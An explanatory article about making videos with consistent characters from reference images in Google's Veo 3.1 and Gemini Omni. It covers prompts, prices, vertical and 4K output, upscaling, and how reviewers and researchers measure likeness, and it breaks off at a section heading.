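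Training on different pictures of the same subject eases the conflict because it weakens the link between identity and pose. The model can then closely match a dog's markings without copying its pose from the reference. Aura combines this with a final training stage that mixes in ordinary videos without references. When Zhou and colleagues left that stage out, movement fell from 64.8 to 50.4 on their measure, and the videos looked much less natural.

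Even so, the conflict remains. Aura produced more movement than the five systems its developers compared it with, but its face-similarity score was well below that of Alibaba's Wan 2.7. Google described a related difficulty in its May 2025 model card for Veo 3, writing that complete consistency in scenes with complex motion "remains a challenge".

Google could therefore deliver both the livelier clips and the steadier characters it promised in January, but making the model follow the reference images more closely would not be enough. Google would probably have needed better training data, better guidance or some other way to separate a character's appearance from its pose. A character who barely moves can look very consistent, so a fair test has to compare clips with similar amounts of movement.

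## How is a clip made from reference images, and where are the limits?

Google's developer guide to Veo 3.1 works through an example that begins with three separate pictures from Nano Banana: a woman with dark hair, a pink feather dress and a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses. In the finished clip, the woman wears the dress and sunglasses as she walks through a shallow lagoon.

### From three pictures to a clip

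The developer's program sends Google a request containing the name of the model, the prompt and a list of reference images. Each entry in the list consists of a picture and its type. All three pictures here have the type "asset", which means Veo should show what's in them rather than imitate their style. An entry has no field for a name, so the developer can use only the prompt to specify which picture is the dress and which is the sunglasses.

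Google leaves most other settings at their defaults, which produce widescreen video at 720p. Clips made from reference images are always eight seconds long, and the setting for people must be the one that allows adults.

Google's server first returns a record of the request, which Google calls an operation, and the program uses it to check every ten seconds whether the clip is ready. Google says the wait ranges from 11 seconds to 6 minutes and is longest at peak hours. The program then has two days to download the clip before Google deletes it. People who use Flow or the Gemini app can upload their pictures and type the prompt without writing any code.

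The JavaScript version of the example is the better one to copy, because the Python version in the July 2026 edition of the guide fails as printed. The Python code defines the sunglasses image under one name and sends it under another. It also doesn't import a module it needs, so it stops with an error before anything reaches Veo.

### What the prompt has to supply

The three pictures don't show what the woman, the dress and the sunglasses have to do with one another. From the pictures alone, the dress could just as well hang in a shop window while the woman walks past. Google's prompt, which is about 100 words long, settles this by stating that she wears both items. It also supplies several things that none of the pictures contains:

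- the setting, a sunny lagoon with clear turquoise water
- the action, a calm walk during which the train of the dress floats behind her
- the camera work, which starts at eye level and slowly pulls back
- the mood, which Google describes as cinematic and dreamlike

The prompt also describes the woman, the dress and the sunglasses in almost the same words as the captions of the three pictures. This repetition gives the model a way to match each phrase to a picture, which reduced mix-ups in ByteDance's Phantom. It would matter more if the clip had two dark-haired women, because nothing else in the request would tell them apart.

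Google's prompt includes nothing about sound, but Veo 3.1 always generates audio, so the model makes up the audio for the lagoon scene. A creator who wants specific audio can describe the sound effects and background noise, and put any spoken words in quotation marks.

A shorter prompt can be enough when the subjects are hard to confuse. In a second example, Google uses a picture of an angler fish and one of a child's princess costume, with a 17-word prompt for a silly cartoon of the fish wearing the costume and waving the wand. The prompt doesn't specify the camera or the setting.

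Google tells users to provide up to three images "of a single person, character, or product". This may mean that each image should show one thing, which fits both the fish and the costume examples. The literal meaning, that all the images should show the same subject, can't be a strict rule, because both examples seem to break it and Google places them directly below the instruction.

The ambiguity matters because Veo accepts only three reference images. A creator can use them for three views of one character or for three different things, and Google doesn't say how much likeness the character loses in the second case. Extra views raised the likeness score of Tencent's HarmoView, but we can't infer the size of the effect in Veo from that.

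### Three scenes with the same woman

A creator might want to continue Google's example as a 24-second story in three clips. The woman wades ashore towards a wooden boat. She boards it and tells the boatman where to go. In a café on an island, she takes off her sunglasses and orders a coffee.

Google's three original pictures would fill all three reference image slots in each request. Only the text prompt would then describe the boat, the boatman and the café, and Veo would invent a new boat for the second clip. It would be better to have an image model combine the woman, the dress and the sunglasses in one picture, as Nguyen did when she gave Veo a picture of Remy already in his Halloween costume. That would leave two slots free for each clip.

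| Scene | In every clip | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wades ashore | The woman in her full outfit, from the front | The same outfit from behind | The boat |
| She boards the boat | The woman in her full outfit, from the front | The boatman | The boat |
| She orders coffee | The woman in her full outfit, from the front | Her face without sunglasses | The café |

The combined picture has drawbacks. If the image model gets her nose slightly wrong, Veo will work from the wrong nose in all three clips. Her face is also smaller in a full-length picture than in a portrait, so it shows less detail. The sunglasses hide her eyes, so the café scene needs the original portrait as well. The prompt for that scene should state that she still wears the feather dress, since the portrait may show other clothes.

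The creator should describe the woman and her outfit in the same words in all three prompts and change only the action, place, camera and sound. A seed won't make up for a vague description. Google says it only slightly improves repeatability in the Veo 3 models, even when the prompt stays the same.

Some details can still change between clips. None of the pictures for the second clip shows the back of the dress, so the train may be shorter than it was on the beach. The sunlight may come from a different direction, and Veo may add a bench on the side of the boat that its picture doesn't show. Her shoes will probably change too if the outfit picture cuts off her feet. If Veo gives her silver sandals in the first clip and the creator likes them, the creator can save a frame that shows them and use it as a reference image for the next clip. But that frame takes one of the three places for reference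 images, and any mistakes in it carry over.

Her voice is harder to control. Veo 3.1 doesn't accept audio as an input, according to Google Cloud, so the creator can't supply a recording for it to imitate. The creator can describe a low, slightly hoarse voice in the prompt, but many voices fit that description, and the woman may sound different in the café than she does with the boatman. The creator could give her lines in only one clip, or record one actor for both scenes and replace Veo's voice in an editing program.

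Extending the second clip would be another way to keep the voice. Google warns that a voice doesn't carry over well unless it is audible in the last second of the existing video, so the woman would have to be talking at the end of the clip. This could work for a longer conversation on the boat, but it is less suitable for a jump to the café, which needs a new place and new light.

### What the story would cost

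Developers pay for Veo by the second, although Google hasn't always made this clear. A user on Google's developer forum pointed out, in a thread titled *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, that Google's AI Studio page listed the price as $0.40 a video, while its documentation listed $0.40 a second. Pika, a video company that resells access to Google's models, listed $0.40 a second in August 2026 for Veo 3.1 video with sound at 720p or 1080p. This supports the per-second price, at which an eight-second clip costs $3.20.

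Veo 3.1 Fast is a quicker and cheaper version of Veo 3.1. In a post quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Omni Flash pricing*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google put the first developer version of Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 a second, "same as Veo 3.1 Fast". Omni has since become cheaper. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a summary of Google's changelog and price page, Google counts each second of 720p video as 5,792 tokens and charges $12 per million tokens, which is just under $0.07 a second. ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026) reported the same figure.

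Most creators will want to redo at least one scene. Google has not published a failure rate, so the number of attempts is an assumption. If one clip in four is usable, the three scenes take 12 attempts on average. The text below the table explains why it also gives the cost of 20 attempts.

| Model, at 720p | Per second | One 8-second clip | 12 clips | 20 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $3.20 | $38.40 | $64.00 |
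| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $0.80 | $9.60 | $16.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $0.56 | $6.72 | $11.20 |

Planning for exactly 12 attempts would be risky. If every attempt has the same one-in-four chance and the creator moves on as soon as a scene works, 12 attempts are enough to finish the story only about 61% of the time, compared with about 91% for 20 attempts. But later scenes may take longer because they have to match the clips already accepted.

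The comparison between models also assumes that they fail equally often, which is unlikely. For any model:

cost per usable clip = length × price per second ÷ share of clips that are usable

At these prices, the standard version costs four times as much as Fast. Fast is therefore cheaper per usable clip unless it produces usable clips less than a quarter as often. If half of the standard clips are usable, each usable one costs $6.40, and Fast would cost more only if fewer than one in eight of its clips were usable. This comparison leaves out the time the creator spends watching rejected clips, which may well be worth more than the difference in price.

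The blog The Rogue Marketing puts the price of Veo 3.1 Lite, the cheapest version, at $0.05 to $0.08 a second and recommends using it for drafts before making the final clip with standard Veo. This is sensible for clips made from text, but it may not work for reference images, because Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Lite accepts them.

Omni offers drafts at 360p, which cost $0.023 a second with version 1.2, or about 18 cents for eight seconds. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos* that 360p drafts in Flow are also faster and use fewer of a subscriber's credits. A draft can show whether the prompt and the pictures work together, but generating the scene again at a higher resolution may produce a different result.

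### The limits, and what Gemini Omni changed

Gemini Omni is the family of models that followed Veo 3.1, and Google released version 1.2 of Omni Flash on 5 November 2026. Google raised the two limits that affect Ingredients to Video most: the number of reference images and the length of a clip. The table compares what developers get from each model.

| | Veo 3.1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
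| Reference images | Up to 3 | Up to 6 |
| Clip length | 8 seconds with reference images | 3 to 15 seconds |
| Longest video after extension | 148 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Correcting a clip | Generate it again | Ask for a change in words |
| Fully supported language | English | English, as of August 2026 |

With room for six reference images, the creator of the boat story could include the woman from the front and from behind, her face without sunglasses, the boat, the boatman and the café, and use the same set for all three clips. But more images may cause more mix-ups, as they can in Phantom, and Google has not published figures for Omni with six.

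A Veo request has separate fields for a first frame and a reference image, so the developer decides which role a picture plays. In Omni 1.1, the picture's role depends on the prompt, according to Google's August guide. This is convenient for casual users, but someone who wants the video to keep a likeness without copying the picture as its opening frame has to say so clearly in the prompt.

Users of Omni 1.2 can set a clip's length to any whole number of seconds from 3 to 15, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The previous version's limit was 10 seconds. At 15 seconds each, a one-minute story takes four Omni clips instead of eight Veo clips, with three joins instead of seven. The woman's dress or voice can change at each join, but a longer clip also gives them more time to drift, so fewer joins don't guarantee a steadier character.

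Veo still allows longer continuous videos than Omni. Developers can extend an eight-second Veo clip up to 20 times by seven seconds, for a total of 148 seconds, but only at 720p. Each turn with Omni 1.2 adds 3 to 10 seconds, up to a total of 30. Needing a shot longer than that is a reason to prefer Veo, but extension and last-frame control alone no longer are, because Google added both to Omni with version 1.1 on 27 August 2026.

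**Corrections.** If the woman's sandals turn from silver to gold halfway through a good Veo clip, a developer has to generate the clip again and may lose what was good about the first version. Omni users can ask for silver sandals and keep the rest. Version 1.1 already supported editing by conversation, and Oberoi reports that 1.2 lets users make successive changes without starting over. Google promises that the model will preserve everything the user doesn't want changed, which would be a large improvement for consistent characters.

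**Language and voice.** Google says that Veo 3.1 fully supports English and that it hasn't evaluated other languages, so a prompt in Spanish may work, but the results can vary. gmagazine described the same restriction for Omni Flash in August and added that users could neither edit a voice nor supply an audio reference. TrustList lists text, pictures and video as inputs for version 1.2, but no separate audio. Google promises more natural speech and better lip-syncing in 1.2, but neither would ensure that a character's voice stays the same from one scene to the next.

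Google's safety filters check prompts, uploaded pictures and finished videos, and can block a clip. Veo 3.1 also sometimes fails to deliver a clip because of a problem with its audio, even if the prompt seems harmless. Google doesn't charge for blocked clips, so the user loses only time, but it does charge for a clip that arrives with the wrong face. Each such failure costs less with Omni because its price is lower.

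The standard and Fast versions of Veo 3.1 both accept reference images in the Gemini API, but Google's documentation is contradictory about Lite. The developer guide specifies eight seconds for Lite clips made with reference images, which implies that Lite accepts them, while Google Cloud lists Lite as accepting text but not images. Lite also can't extend a video, so standard or Fast is the safer choice for a story with a recurring character.

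The Gemini API returns one Veo 3.1 clip per request, while Google Cloud's platform for businesses can return up to four for the same prompt. Creators who expect to reject most attempts can use the business platform to compare four versions at once, though each one presumably adds to the bill.

Google claims that Omni 1.2 is also more consistent. Nangia (2026) announced "stronger consistency" and a 30% price cut in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, and Oberoi quotes Google as promising less drift during movement and camera transitions. Google compares the model with earlier versions of Omni, so these claims don't establish that it keeps a character more consistent than Veo 3.1 does. TrustList found no independent test of the new model.

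### Where Veo 3.1 is still available

Omni has replaced Veo as Google's main video model for consumers, but Veo 3.1 remains available to developers and businesses.

Google released Omni to the public before giving developers a preview on 30 June 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced that Omni Flash was available to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow, and to everyone for free in YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create. By July, Build Fast with AI, a site that reviews AI tools, was describing Omni Flash as the consumer video model and Veo 3.1 as a model for developers.

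At launch, only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, could use the newest version, Omni 1.2, in the Gemini app. Google also brought it to Flow and offered 15-second clips in Google Vids at no extra cost. Oberoi noted that Google had not made clear whether free users would get all the new functions in either product.

Flow's position is also less clear than the Gemini app's. Keverenge describes Omni as expanding what users can do in Flow, including using video references to keep a character consistent. A video reference could show the woman from several sides as she turns, which would otherwise take several pictures.

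By mid-October 2026, Google had set no end date for Veo 3.1 in its Gemini API changelog. When it shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3 on 30 June, it directed their users to Veo 3.1, even though the Gemini Omni preview opened the same day. Veo 3.1 is still a preview in the Gemini API, though. Google DeepMind's website still lists Veo under specialised models, separately from Omni.

Google Cloud gives businesses a firmer commitment, saying it will retire the standard and Fast versions on its platform no earlier than 4 May 2027. It says models may remain in the Gemini API after they leave that platform. Lite is still in preview on Google Cloud and has no retirement date there.

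These dates matter most to people making a series. A new model may interpret the same reference images differently, so a character could change between episodes even if the creator reuses the same images and descriptions. Omni users have already faced such a switch. According to TrustList, Google has automatically sent requests for Omni 1.1 to version 1.2 since 3 December 2026. For a series that began on Veo 3.1, the business version is the safer choice until at least May 2027.

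## What do vertical and 4K output add?

With vertical output, creators don't have to crop a wide video to make it vertical, which would discard about two-thirds of the picture. 4K output gives a clip enough pixels for a large screen, but software estimates much of the added detail. Neither feature makes a character look more like the reference image.

### Why cropping works badly

Suppose Veo makes a wide 1080p clip of Remy, the Shih Tzu, ordering coffee at a counter. Each frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. A full-height 9:16 crop is about 608 pixels wide (1,080 × 9/16), so it keeps about 32% of the frame. To fill an upright screen of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, an editing program has to enlarge the crop by about 78% in each direction, which softens the picture.

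The damage to the composition is harder to repair. If Remy stands on the left of the wide frame and the barista on the right, a vertical crop can fit only one of them. An editor can slide the crop from one to the other, but this adds an unplanned camera movement. The editor could also keep the whole wide picture and put bars above and below it, but it would then fill only 32% of the upright screen. Google Cloud's *VideoGenerationModelParams*, a reference page for developers, lists cropping and padding as ways to resize a video, with padding as the default.

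Native vertical video lets Veo compose the shot for a tall frame from the start, for example by having the barista lean over the counter above Remy. Android Authority wrote that the January update keeps subjects centred and arranges motion vertically, but it was relaying Google's claims and reported no test.

A tall frame suits a single standing figure. A woman shown from head to toe can be at most 1,080 pixels tall in a wide 1080p frame, compared with 1,920 in an upright one. Her face can cover about three times as many pixels, leaving more room for the details that make her recognisable. Two people side by side have to be smaller or stand closer together in a tall frame. The setting can also suffer, because a wide photograph of a café may show little of the ceiling or floor, and Veo has to fill in the rest.

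Veo could generate vertical video from text alone before it could do so from reference images. Google added 9:16 output and 1080p to Veo 3 in the same 2025 update, although its developer guide lists 1080p for that model only in the wide format. Wide and vertical frames contain the same number of pixels, so the "faster results" that Fortin promised developers probably come from not having to crop wide video.

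### How upscaling adds detail

The table gives the standard frame sizes and shows what a vertical crop would leave of each wide frame.

| Resolution | Wide frame | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p | Vertical crop of the wide frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 1,280 × 720 | 921,600 | 1 | 405 × 720 |
| 1080p | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,073,600 | 2.25 times | About 608 × 1,080 |
| 4K | 3,840 × 2,160 | 8,294,400 | 9 times | 1,215 × 2,160 |

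A 4K frame has nine times the pixels of a 720p frame and four times those of a 1080p frame, so an upscaler that starts from 720p has to turn every pixel into a block of nine. Simple software fills the block by blending neighbouring colours, which makes the picture larger but no more detailed. A learned upscaler trains on sharp videos and degraded copies of them to learn what detail usually belongs with a given blur. Where the small frame shows a soft brown edge on Remy's ear, the learned upscaler might draw separate hairs that look plausible but weren't in the original frame.

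Video is harder to upscale than a photograph because the frames also have to be consistent with one another, as *InfVSR* (2025) points out. If the upscaler puts a hair on an ear at the left of its block of pixels in one frame and at the right in the next, the ear will shimmer. An eight-second clip has 192 frames to keep consistent.

Upscalers therefore share information between frames. Some add network layers that work across time, and others use the motion in the video to keep details attached to moving objects, according to the survey *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution* (2025). *InfVSR* divides a long video into chunks and passes information from each chunk to the next.

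Detailed video is harder to keep stable, because the individual hairs in a coat can flicker once they are visible. *One-Step Diffusion for Detail-Rich and Temporally Consistent Video Super-Resolution* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods often sacrifice detail to keep frames consistent. The paper's system first trains a small set of added parameters to find what stays stable in the low-quality video, then freezes them and trains a second set to add detail without disturbing that stability.

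Published systems can already do this for AI-generated video. *PatchVSR* (2025) demonstrates upscaling from 720p to 4K. *Stream-DiffVSR* (2025) reports less flicker and steadier textures than earlier systems, and its examples include AI-generated frames. However, each system's developers chose the examples, and *Stream-DiffVSR* tracked how errors build up over clips of only 100 frames, about half the length of a Veo clip. Google called its upscaler "state-of-the-art" in January without publishing a comparison.

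### What upscaling can't repair

Google's example of the woman in a pink feather dress shows where upscaling helps. It can separate feathers that run together at 720p, sharpen the edge of her sunglasses and add some texture to her skin. In a close-up, the 720p frame already contains the shape of her eyes and mouth, so the upscaled version may look much better on a large screen.

Upscaling to 4K won't correct a face that Veo got wrong. An ordinary upscaler works from the finished video and has no photograph of the person to compare it with, so it sharpens a misshapen nose without fixing it. The same applies to a missing button, a swapped jacket or a café that has changed since the last clip.

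Upscaling could make a likeness worse. If her face is 30 pixels wide in a distant shot at 720p, it becomes 90 pixels wide in 4K, and the upscaler has to fill in detail around her eyelids and the corners of her mouth. That detail may suit most faces but not hers. She could then look slightly different in the distant shot and the close-up, even if both clips matched at 720p. Using the reference images during upscaling might reduce this problem, but Google hasn't said whether its upscaler does this.

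### Does Veo generate 4K directly?

Google's January announcement described 4K output as upscaled, but its developer guide says Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" 720p, 1080p or 4K video. The evidence better supports upscaling.

In Flow, users upscale a finished clip in a separate step. Google Cloud's reference page also lists "upscale" as a separate task from making a video from text or reference images. Google Cloud later offered a Veo upscaler in a private preview that accepts existing video from Veo, other AI models or ordinary cameras. The upscaler can therefore produce 4K video without generating the scene again.

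The prices also fit this account. Moving from 720p to 4K adds $0.20 a second for both standard Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast, even though standard costs four times as much as Fast at 720p. A price table in The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* shows that the difference stayed at $0.20 when Google made Fast cheaper in April 2026. We would expect a fixed charge if the same upscaler processes clips from both models. But companies set prices for many reasons, and the difference is $0.17 for silent Fast clips on Google Cloud.

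"Directly" probably means that a developer can get a 4K file with a single request. The distinction between generating and upscaling can also depend on what counts as the model. The survey describes Google's earlier Imagen Video as a chain of diffusion models, some of which generated video and some of which raised its resolution. Someone could reasonably say that such a chain generates high-resolution video directly, even though it contains upscalers.

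### What 4K costs and where it works

Google's price list for the Gemini API gives these prices for video with sound, as of August 2026.

| Version | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | 4K, per second | Extra cost of 4K over 720p for 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $1.60 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $0.08 | Not available | Not available |

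A 4K clip from standard Veo costs $4.80, 50% more than the same clip at 1080p. With Fast, a 4K clip costs three times as much as a 720p one.

Generating every attempt in 4K can spend most of the surcharge on rejected clips. In the earlier example of a three-scene story, 20 attempts with standard Veo cost $64. In 4K they would cost $96, and $27.20 of the extra $32 would go to upscaling the 17 rejected clips. A developer could instead work at 1080p, which costs no more than 720p with standard Veo, and put only the three chosen clips through a separate upscaler.

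Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Veo 3.1 Fast supports 4K. The Gemini API guide and price list both include it. Google Cloud's specification lists 1080p as Fast's maximum, but its *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives a 4K price for Fast. Developers can be fairly confident that Fast supports 4K in the Gemini API. Businesses using Google Cloud should test a 4K request before relying on it. Google Cloud says it doesn't charge for requests that return an error, so a rejected request should cost nothing.

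Veo produces 1080p and 4K only in eight-second clips, the length it always uses with reference images. Extension works only at 720p, so creators can't extend a 4K clip and need another tool to upscale a longer video made by extension.

The Gemini app, Google Vids and YouTube lacked 4K at launch, but this mattered little for vertical clips because 4K looks only slightly better on a phone.

In Flow, only Ultra subscribers can upscale to 4K, according to Google's help page on Flow credits. Upscaling a clip costs 50 credits, five times what Ultra subscribers pay to generate it with Veo 3.1 Fast. Google scheduled the standard and Fast versions for retirement from Flow on 5 December 2026, which leaves Lite, which generates at 720p, as the only Veo model there. Ultra subscribers can still upscale clips from Gemini Omni Flash 1.2, at 50 credits for clips of up to ten seconds and five more credits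 for each additional second.

### Is it ready for professional production?

Google promised "broadcast-ready resolution" in January. A 4K frame has as many pixels as ultra-high-definition television, but broadcasters and film companies also have requirements unrelated to resolution.

Veo 3.1 produces 24 frames a second, the usual rate for cinema. Television in much of Europe uses 25. Playing an 8-second Veo clip at that rate shortens it to 7.68 seconds and slightly raises the pitch of voices unless an editor corrects it. Converting the clip to the 30 frames common in American television means repeating or generating frames, which can make movement less smooth. Google Cloud's reference page includes a frame-rate setting, but its specification for Veo 3.1 lists only 24.

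Eight seconds is long enough for most shots in an edited film or advertisement. But a 30-second commercial needs at least four Veo clips, and the higher resolution makes small differences between them easier to see.

Google Cloud delivers MP4 files and compresses them by default, but its reference page also offers a "lossless" setting, which produces larger files and prevents further damage before editing. The page lists only 720p and 1080p as resolutions, so it's unclear from the page whether the lossless setting works with 4K.

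Google Cloud's specification doesn't give the video's colour depth, and it can't be inferred from the file type, because an MP4 can hold either 8-bit or 10-bit video. Ordinary 8-bit video has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, while the 10-bit video common in professional work has 1,024. When an editor darkens a sunset, the smooth sky is more likely to break into bands in 8-bit video.

4K output would give editors some room to crop. A production that will finish at 1080p can use a quarter of a 4K frame to make a medium shot closer without enlarging the image. A vertical crop of a 4K frame also has enough pixels for a 1080p phone video, although the composition still suffers. In both cases, the viewer sees the detail estimated by the upscaler at a larger size. The woman, her dress and the lagoon are also in a single image layer, so an editor who wants to change only the water has to separate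 it from her first.

Google has advertised 4K prematurely before. Fortune (2024) reported that Veo 2 could generate video at up to 4K, but Google Cloud's price list offers Veo 2 only at 720p. The January update did make 4K available to developers. In August, Google (2026) made a similar promise for Gemini Omni, describing its 1080p and 4K exports from Flow as ready for "broadcast editing workflows". Veo's 4K files may already be good enough for online advertising or a short background shot. A company making a television programme should check a finished file against the broadcaster's technical rules before generating the rest.

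## Do early examples and tests show more consistent characters?

Early examples show that Veo 3.1 can keep the same character from one scene to another, but not that the January update made it better at this. There is no known side-by-side comparison of the October and January versions. Google and its Chinese rival Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video models, have both published results of tests in which people compared clips made with Ingredients to Video, but they ran those tests before the update.

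### What the demonstrations show

Google supported its January claims with clips it had chosen itself. Google DeepMind's general page about Veo, *Re-designed for greater realism*, has a better demonstration of consistency across scenes. It pairs one picture of a monster with three short prompts, in which the "cute monster" walks towards the camera, swims underwater and walks through a land of sweets. The prompts contain almost no description of the monster, so its shape and colouring have to come from the picture.

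Showing one character in three settings is the right kind of test, because each clip is generated from scratch. But Google DeepMind doesn't date the clips, identify the version of Veo that made them or give the number of attempts, so the clips can't show that consistency improved in January. An invented monster is also an easy subject, because few people would notice a slightly wider nose on a creature they have seen only once, while most would notice it on someone they know. Changes are even harder to notice underwater, where the light alters the creature's colours.

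Companies that offer Veo to their own customers publish similar examples. Scenario's *Veo 3.1 - The Essentials*, an undated help page, describes combining a picture of a woman with one of a shampoo bottle to make a video in the style of a customer review. Scenario says Veo preserved both. The bottle is a useful addition because its shape and label have to stay the same while it is handled. But this is one clip, chosen by a company with a commercial interest in the feature. It shows that a good result is possible, which Nguyen's Halloween clips of Remy, the Shih Tzu, had already shown in October.

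### What reviewers tested

Most of the January coverage repeated Google's claims. Whitwam's *Google’s updated Veo model can make vertical videos from reference images* (2026), in Ars Technica, said that results "should be more consistent". The Verge's *Google’s Veo now turns portrait images into vertical AI videos* said that Veo "should now ensure a character looks the same" in different clips and environments. Both sentences describe expectations rather than results. eWeek's *Google’s Veo 3.1 Can Turn Your Photos Into Viral-Ready Videos* (2026) summarised the announcement two days later. The PetaPixel and No Film School articles also do not describe any clips that their writers made.

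Some reviewers tested Veo 3.1 themselves, but without using Ingredients to Video. In the most thorough comparison, *AI video supertest* (about February 2026), dantaylorwatt gave 15 models five challenges and named Veo 3.1 the overall winner.

One challenge was designed partly to test character consistency. The prompt asked for a close-up of an elderly woman's hands around a china teacup, with a gold signet ring engraved "SG" on her middle finger. It then asked for a zoom out to a small room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers, followed by a cut to the same woman in surgical scrubs, wearing the ring on a necklace while she removes an appendix.

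Veo gave the woman two engraved rings instead of one and left out the zoom. Like every other model, it turned the ring on the necklace into a pendant. But dantaylorwatt judged that Veo produced the most realistic footage, the most consistent character and the best continuity between the two scenes. Kling 3.0 handled the camera well but got the hands and the ring wrong and didn't keep the woman consistent.

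This was a hard test, since the woman changed her clothes, surroundings and activity within one clip. However, Veo could generate any elderly woman and only had to keep her appearance consistent for a few seconds. With reference images, it would have had to match a particular woman and then match her again in the next clip. The review also doesn't give the number of attempts per model.

Another challenge did use a picture, which showed the reviewer in three guises, with a prompt for the "3 British men" to discuss the weather. Only Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0 made all three talk in turn, and Kling won because some of Veo's lip-syncing was misplaced. But this image-to-video test used a single picture of all three men, so it provides little evidence about combining separate reference images.

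Curious Refuge's *Veo 3.1 (Quality)*, an undated review from an AI filmmaking site, gave Veo 6.8 out of 10 for temporal consistency, its lowest score in five categories. The reviewers found that hair, clothing and lighting stayed steady in close shots with small gestures. Fast movement and crowds produced flicker and stretching, which they called "more of a 'wobble' than a glitch". Their published examples come from text prompts, and they judged how stable the picture was from frame to frame, which doesn't show whether a character will look the same in the next clip.

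The closest thing to a before-and-after test compares Veo 3.0 with Veo 3.1. In *Veo 3.1 Update*, a post dated 25 February on a Duke University site, Toback (2026) reused a text prompt for an American Civil War scene that Veo 3.0 had handled the previous summer. Toback preferred the old result and thought the new one was so sharp that it looked like a soap opera, although its sound was a little crisper. The comparison can't separate the effect of the January update from that of the October release, and the prompt had no reference images.

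Complaints are just as hard to connect with the update. In *Major Identity Drift and Character Consistency Failure in Video-to-Video Generation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Flow user describes trying to add a character called Kadir to footage of an empty coastal walkway. The user first set up a character profile from a sharp, neutral portrait and a description of Kadir's body and outfit. When that failed, the user attached full-body and profile pictures directly. After 20 to 30 attempts, Flow was still generating a person with a different face, though the clothes were sometimes the right colour.

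A second user had the same problem, especially with Omni Flash, so at least part of the thread dates from after January. A third, who was animating a photograph with either Veo 3.1 Lite or the "normal" Veo, reported that faces changed soon after the first frame. These are serious failures, but no user describes an ordinary Ingredients to Video request. The first was editing existing footage, and the third was using a photograph as the first frame. A forum staff member sent the users to Flow's feedback form without identifying a cause.

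Even a careful creator could miss a real improvement by making too few clips. Suppose the October version kept a character recognisable in 50% of clips and the January version in 70%. A creator who made five clips with each would see the older version do as well or better about 36% of the time. A single pair of clips, the usual format for comparisons on social media, would be even less reliable.

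### How researchers measure a likeness

For human faces, researchers usually start with a face-recognition network. It turns each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and is trained so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

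A score of 1 means that the directions are identical. Lower scores mean that the network finds the faces less alike.

In a simplified example where each embedding has only two numbers, the portrait of the woman in the pink feather dress from Google's developer guide has the embedding (1, 0). All the embeddings have a length of 1, so we can leave out the division. The first frame below has a similarity to the portrait of 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28, or 0.96.

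| Frame | Embedding | Similarity to her portrait | Similarity to the previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | |
| Middle | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Last | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.95 |

By the end of the clip, the woman looks like a different person, but each frame looks much like the one before, so a test that compares only neighbouring frames would give the clip a high score.

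For this reason, *MBench* (2026), a test of how well video models remember what they have shown, compares each frame with the average of all the person's embeddings in the video, rather than with neighbouring frames. This works better for long videos in which someone leaves and returns. But in the short example, the score would still be 0.97, because the average has drifted along with the face.

*Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) instead builds its standard from the first few usable views of a subject in the video. It reports how far the subject drifts from that standard, both on average and in the worst frame. The worst frame matters to creators because one second with the wrong face can spoil an otherwise good clip.

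Neither method uses the user's reference image. If Veo generated the wrong woman but kept her appearance identical throughout, both would give it an excellent score. For example, every frame might be (0.60, 0.80), so the frames would match each other exactly but have a similarity of only 0.60 to the portrait. Testing Ingredients to Video therefore requires comparing the output with the reference image as well as comparing clips with each other.

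Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, because each face-recognition network has its own scale. A similarity of 0.60 may be good on one and poor on another. *Vera* also argues that general tests of reference-image video are often too weak for videos of people. Its own test has 100 cases, 70 with one person and the rest with several, and each case was run with more than one seed. The reference images show the person clearly but aren't nearly identical views.

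### Objects, clothes and settings

A face score would miss a change in the feather dress, and it doesn't work for the boat or the café. For these, researchers isolate the object in the frame and compare more general image features.

*Kaleido* (2025), a paper on an open-source system for several subjects, describes one such score. Its software finds the subject in each frame, removes the background and extracts features with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It compares these features with those of every reference image of the subject, keeps the highest similarity for each frame and averages the results over the video. If a frame shows the dress from behind and scores 0.62 against the front view and 0.88 against the back view, only the 0.88 counts. The model is therefore not penalized when the dress correctly looks different from another angle.

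CLIP can still miss details that matter to a creator. Two pink feather dresses may have very similar CLIP features even if one has sleeves and the other doesn't. *MBench* has a separate score for clothes, hair and accessories, which it calculates by isolating the whole figure and comparing it over time. This score could detect a missing sleeve more easily than a face score, but a small change such as a different earring would have little effect on whole-body features.

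The right way to score a video's background depends on whether the user wants to keep the one in the reference image. *Kaleido* gives a higher background score when the two are less alike. That works if the reference is a portrait taken in a kitchen and the user wants a video of the woman at a lagoon. But if the user supplies a picture of a café as the setting, a model that reproduced the café accurately would get a lower score.

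### How a frozen clip can score well

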